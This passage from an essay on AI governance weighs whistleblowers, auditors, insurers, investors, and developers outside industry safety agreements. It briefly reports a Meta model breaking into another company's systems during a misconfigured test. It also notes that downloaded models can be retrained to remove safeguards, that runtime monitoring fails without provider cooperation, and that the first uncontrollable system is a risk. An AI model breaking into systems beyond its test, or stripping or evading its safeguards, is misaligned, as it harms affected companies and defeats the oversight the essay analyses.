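Employees know things that no published document contains, including whether managers ignored a warning. But many own shares in their company, which gives them a reason to stay silent, and some who speak up may have a personal grievance or know only part of what happened. An outside body should therefore treat a complaint as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

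The companies' promises to protect such employees are voluntary commitments too. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before pursuing a serious concern and not to rely on company commitments alone. OpenAI's history supports this advice, because until 2024 the company threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped the clause after the news site Vox reported on it.

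Legal protection for whistleblowers is still patchy. In November 2026 the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed whistleblowing among ten gaps in the rules on AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Anthropic wants the law to require anonymous reporting channels for contractors as well as employees, and to ban contracts that stop people from going to the authorities. Including contractors would close a gap in California's law, and it matters because outside firms run some of the most dangerous tests. When a Meta model broke into another company's systems in 2026, a contractor had set up the test environment incorrectly, according to Nolan.

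Auditors can compare several companies and notice when one is doing worse, but they want to keep their clients. Even an honest auditor can only report its findings. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures. She wants agreed ways to measure risk, a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find, and a channel for telling outsiders about failed checks.

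Insurers have a financial reason to find out which developers are careless. The nuclear industry's insurer sees INPO's evaluation reports, and an AI insurer could likewise demand to see audits and charge careless developers more. But an insurer, like a company with limited liability, has no reason to care about damage beyond the most it would have to pay. Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and there are none for the worst risks. They are therefore likely to help most with frequent, moderate harms, such as data breaches.

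Investors can ask for information and vote against directors. An investor who owns shares in only one developer wants it to win, but a pension fund that owns shares in most of them cares less about which comes first, and would suffer with the rest of the economy if one caused a disaster. Such funds might support limits that applied to every company. But their votes count for little at a company like Meta, because Zuckerberg controls it.

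### Developers outside the agreements

Smaller developers worry that the leading companies will write rules that keep them out. Hassabis would exempt start-ups whose models are below the frontier, and Lehane also wants small developers left alone. An exemption spares them the cost of complying but gives them no say in where the threshold is set. Small developers are also biased, since they gain customers if only their larger competitors have to wait.

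Nolan reports that the White House framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers disagree about whether this helps them, because they avoid a month's delay but customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The framework also appears to leave out the models that worry Washington most, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI and are close behind the leading American models.

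An agreement among American companies cannot bind these developers, and how much that matters depends on the danger. If the worst risk is the first system that humans can't control, restraint by the leading companies helps for as long as they stay ahead. If the worst risk is criminals using AI to make weapons, the leading companies' safeguards help only until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. If outsiders are six months behind, that delay would be about six months.

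If the leading developers slowed down, their lead would shrink, but perhaps by less than it seems. Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months. If so, the followers' progress depends partly on the leaders' work, and the followers would also slow down once they had less to copy.

Technical controls do not close the gap either. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to govern AI models while they are running, such as monitoring how people use them. Commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari found that these controls are reliable only if the provider cooperates, and that none of the 20 is adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself. Someone who downloads a model can also retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards.

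Governments have more influence over outsiders than companies do. Hassabis would apply the same tests to every frontier model offered in the United States, foreign or domestic, open or closed. OpenAI would ban federal agencies from using unevaluated models. Either rule would give foreign companies that want American customers a reason to submit to tests, but neither could undo the release of a model that people had already downloaded. This is why the British committee listed stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap. Meta, which plans to release more open models, opposes restrictions on foreign ones, arguing that they would leave people with worse AI and concentrate power in fewer companies.

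Chinese developers could also take part directly. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test one another's models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports. Rivals would be strict judges, though they might exaggerate faults. Each company would also fear that the others would copy its work. Letting rivals test a model through a restricted connection, without giving them its weights, would reduce the risk of copying.

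There is some basis for including Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry association, which include testing their models for serious dangers. The commitments resemble those made at the Seoul summit and are just as hard for outsiders to check. Chinese and foreign companies could start with something that reveals few secrets, such as a shared format for reporting incidents. Limits on the speed of development would also need their governments' involvement, because neither group could verify what the other was training.
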